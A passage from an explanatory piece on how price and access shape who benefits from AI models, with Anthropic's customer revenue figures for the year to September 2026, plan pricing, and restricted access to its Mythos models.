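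Whether that is enough depends on the work. A better draft of a letter is useful no matter what tools other people have. But a small law firm may face a large one that spends $500 on agents to search for precedents with the best model available. If those agents find a case that the small firm's cheaper model misses, the small firm can lose even though its tools are much better than a year earlier.

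Large customers buy far more than small ones. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000. They accounted for 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230 each, slightly less than the $240 a year that a $20 monthly plan costs.

Large customers don't always pay less per token, though. A freelancer on a $100-a-month plan can use Claude Fable within the plan's limits and may pay far less per token than a company billed at list price. The people most clearly priced out are those who can't afford the plan, including many students and small businesses in poorer countries, and those who need many agents working at once.

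Anthropic offers its Mythos models, which have different safeguards from Fable, only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. A two-person security firm might be able to pay for Mythos and still not get access.
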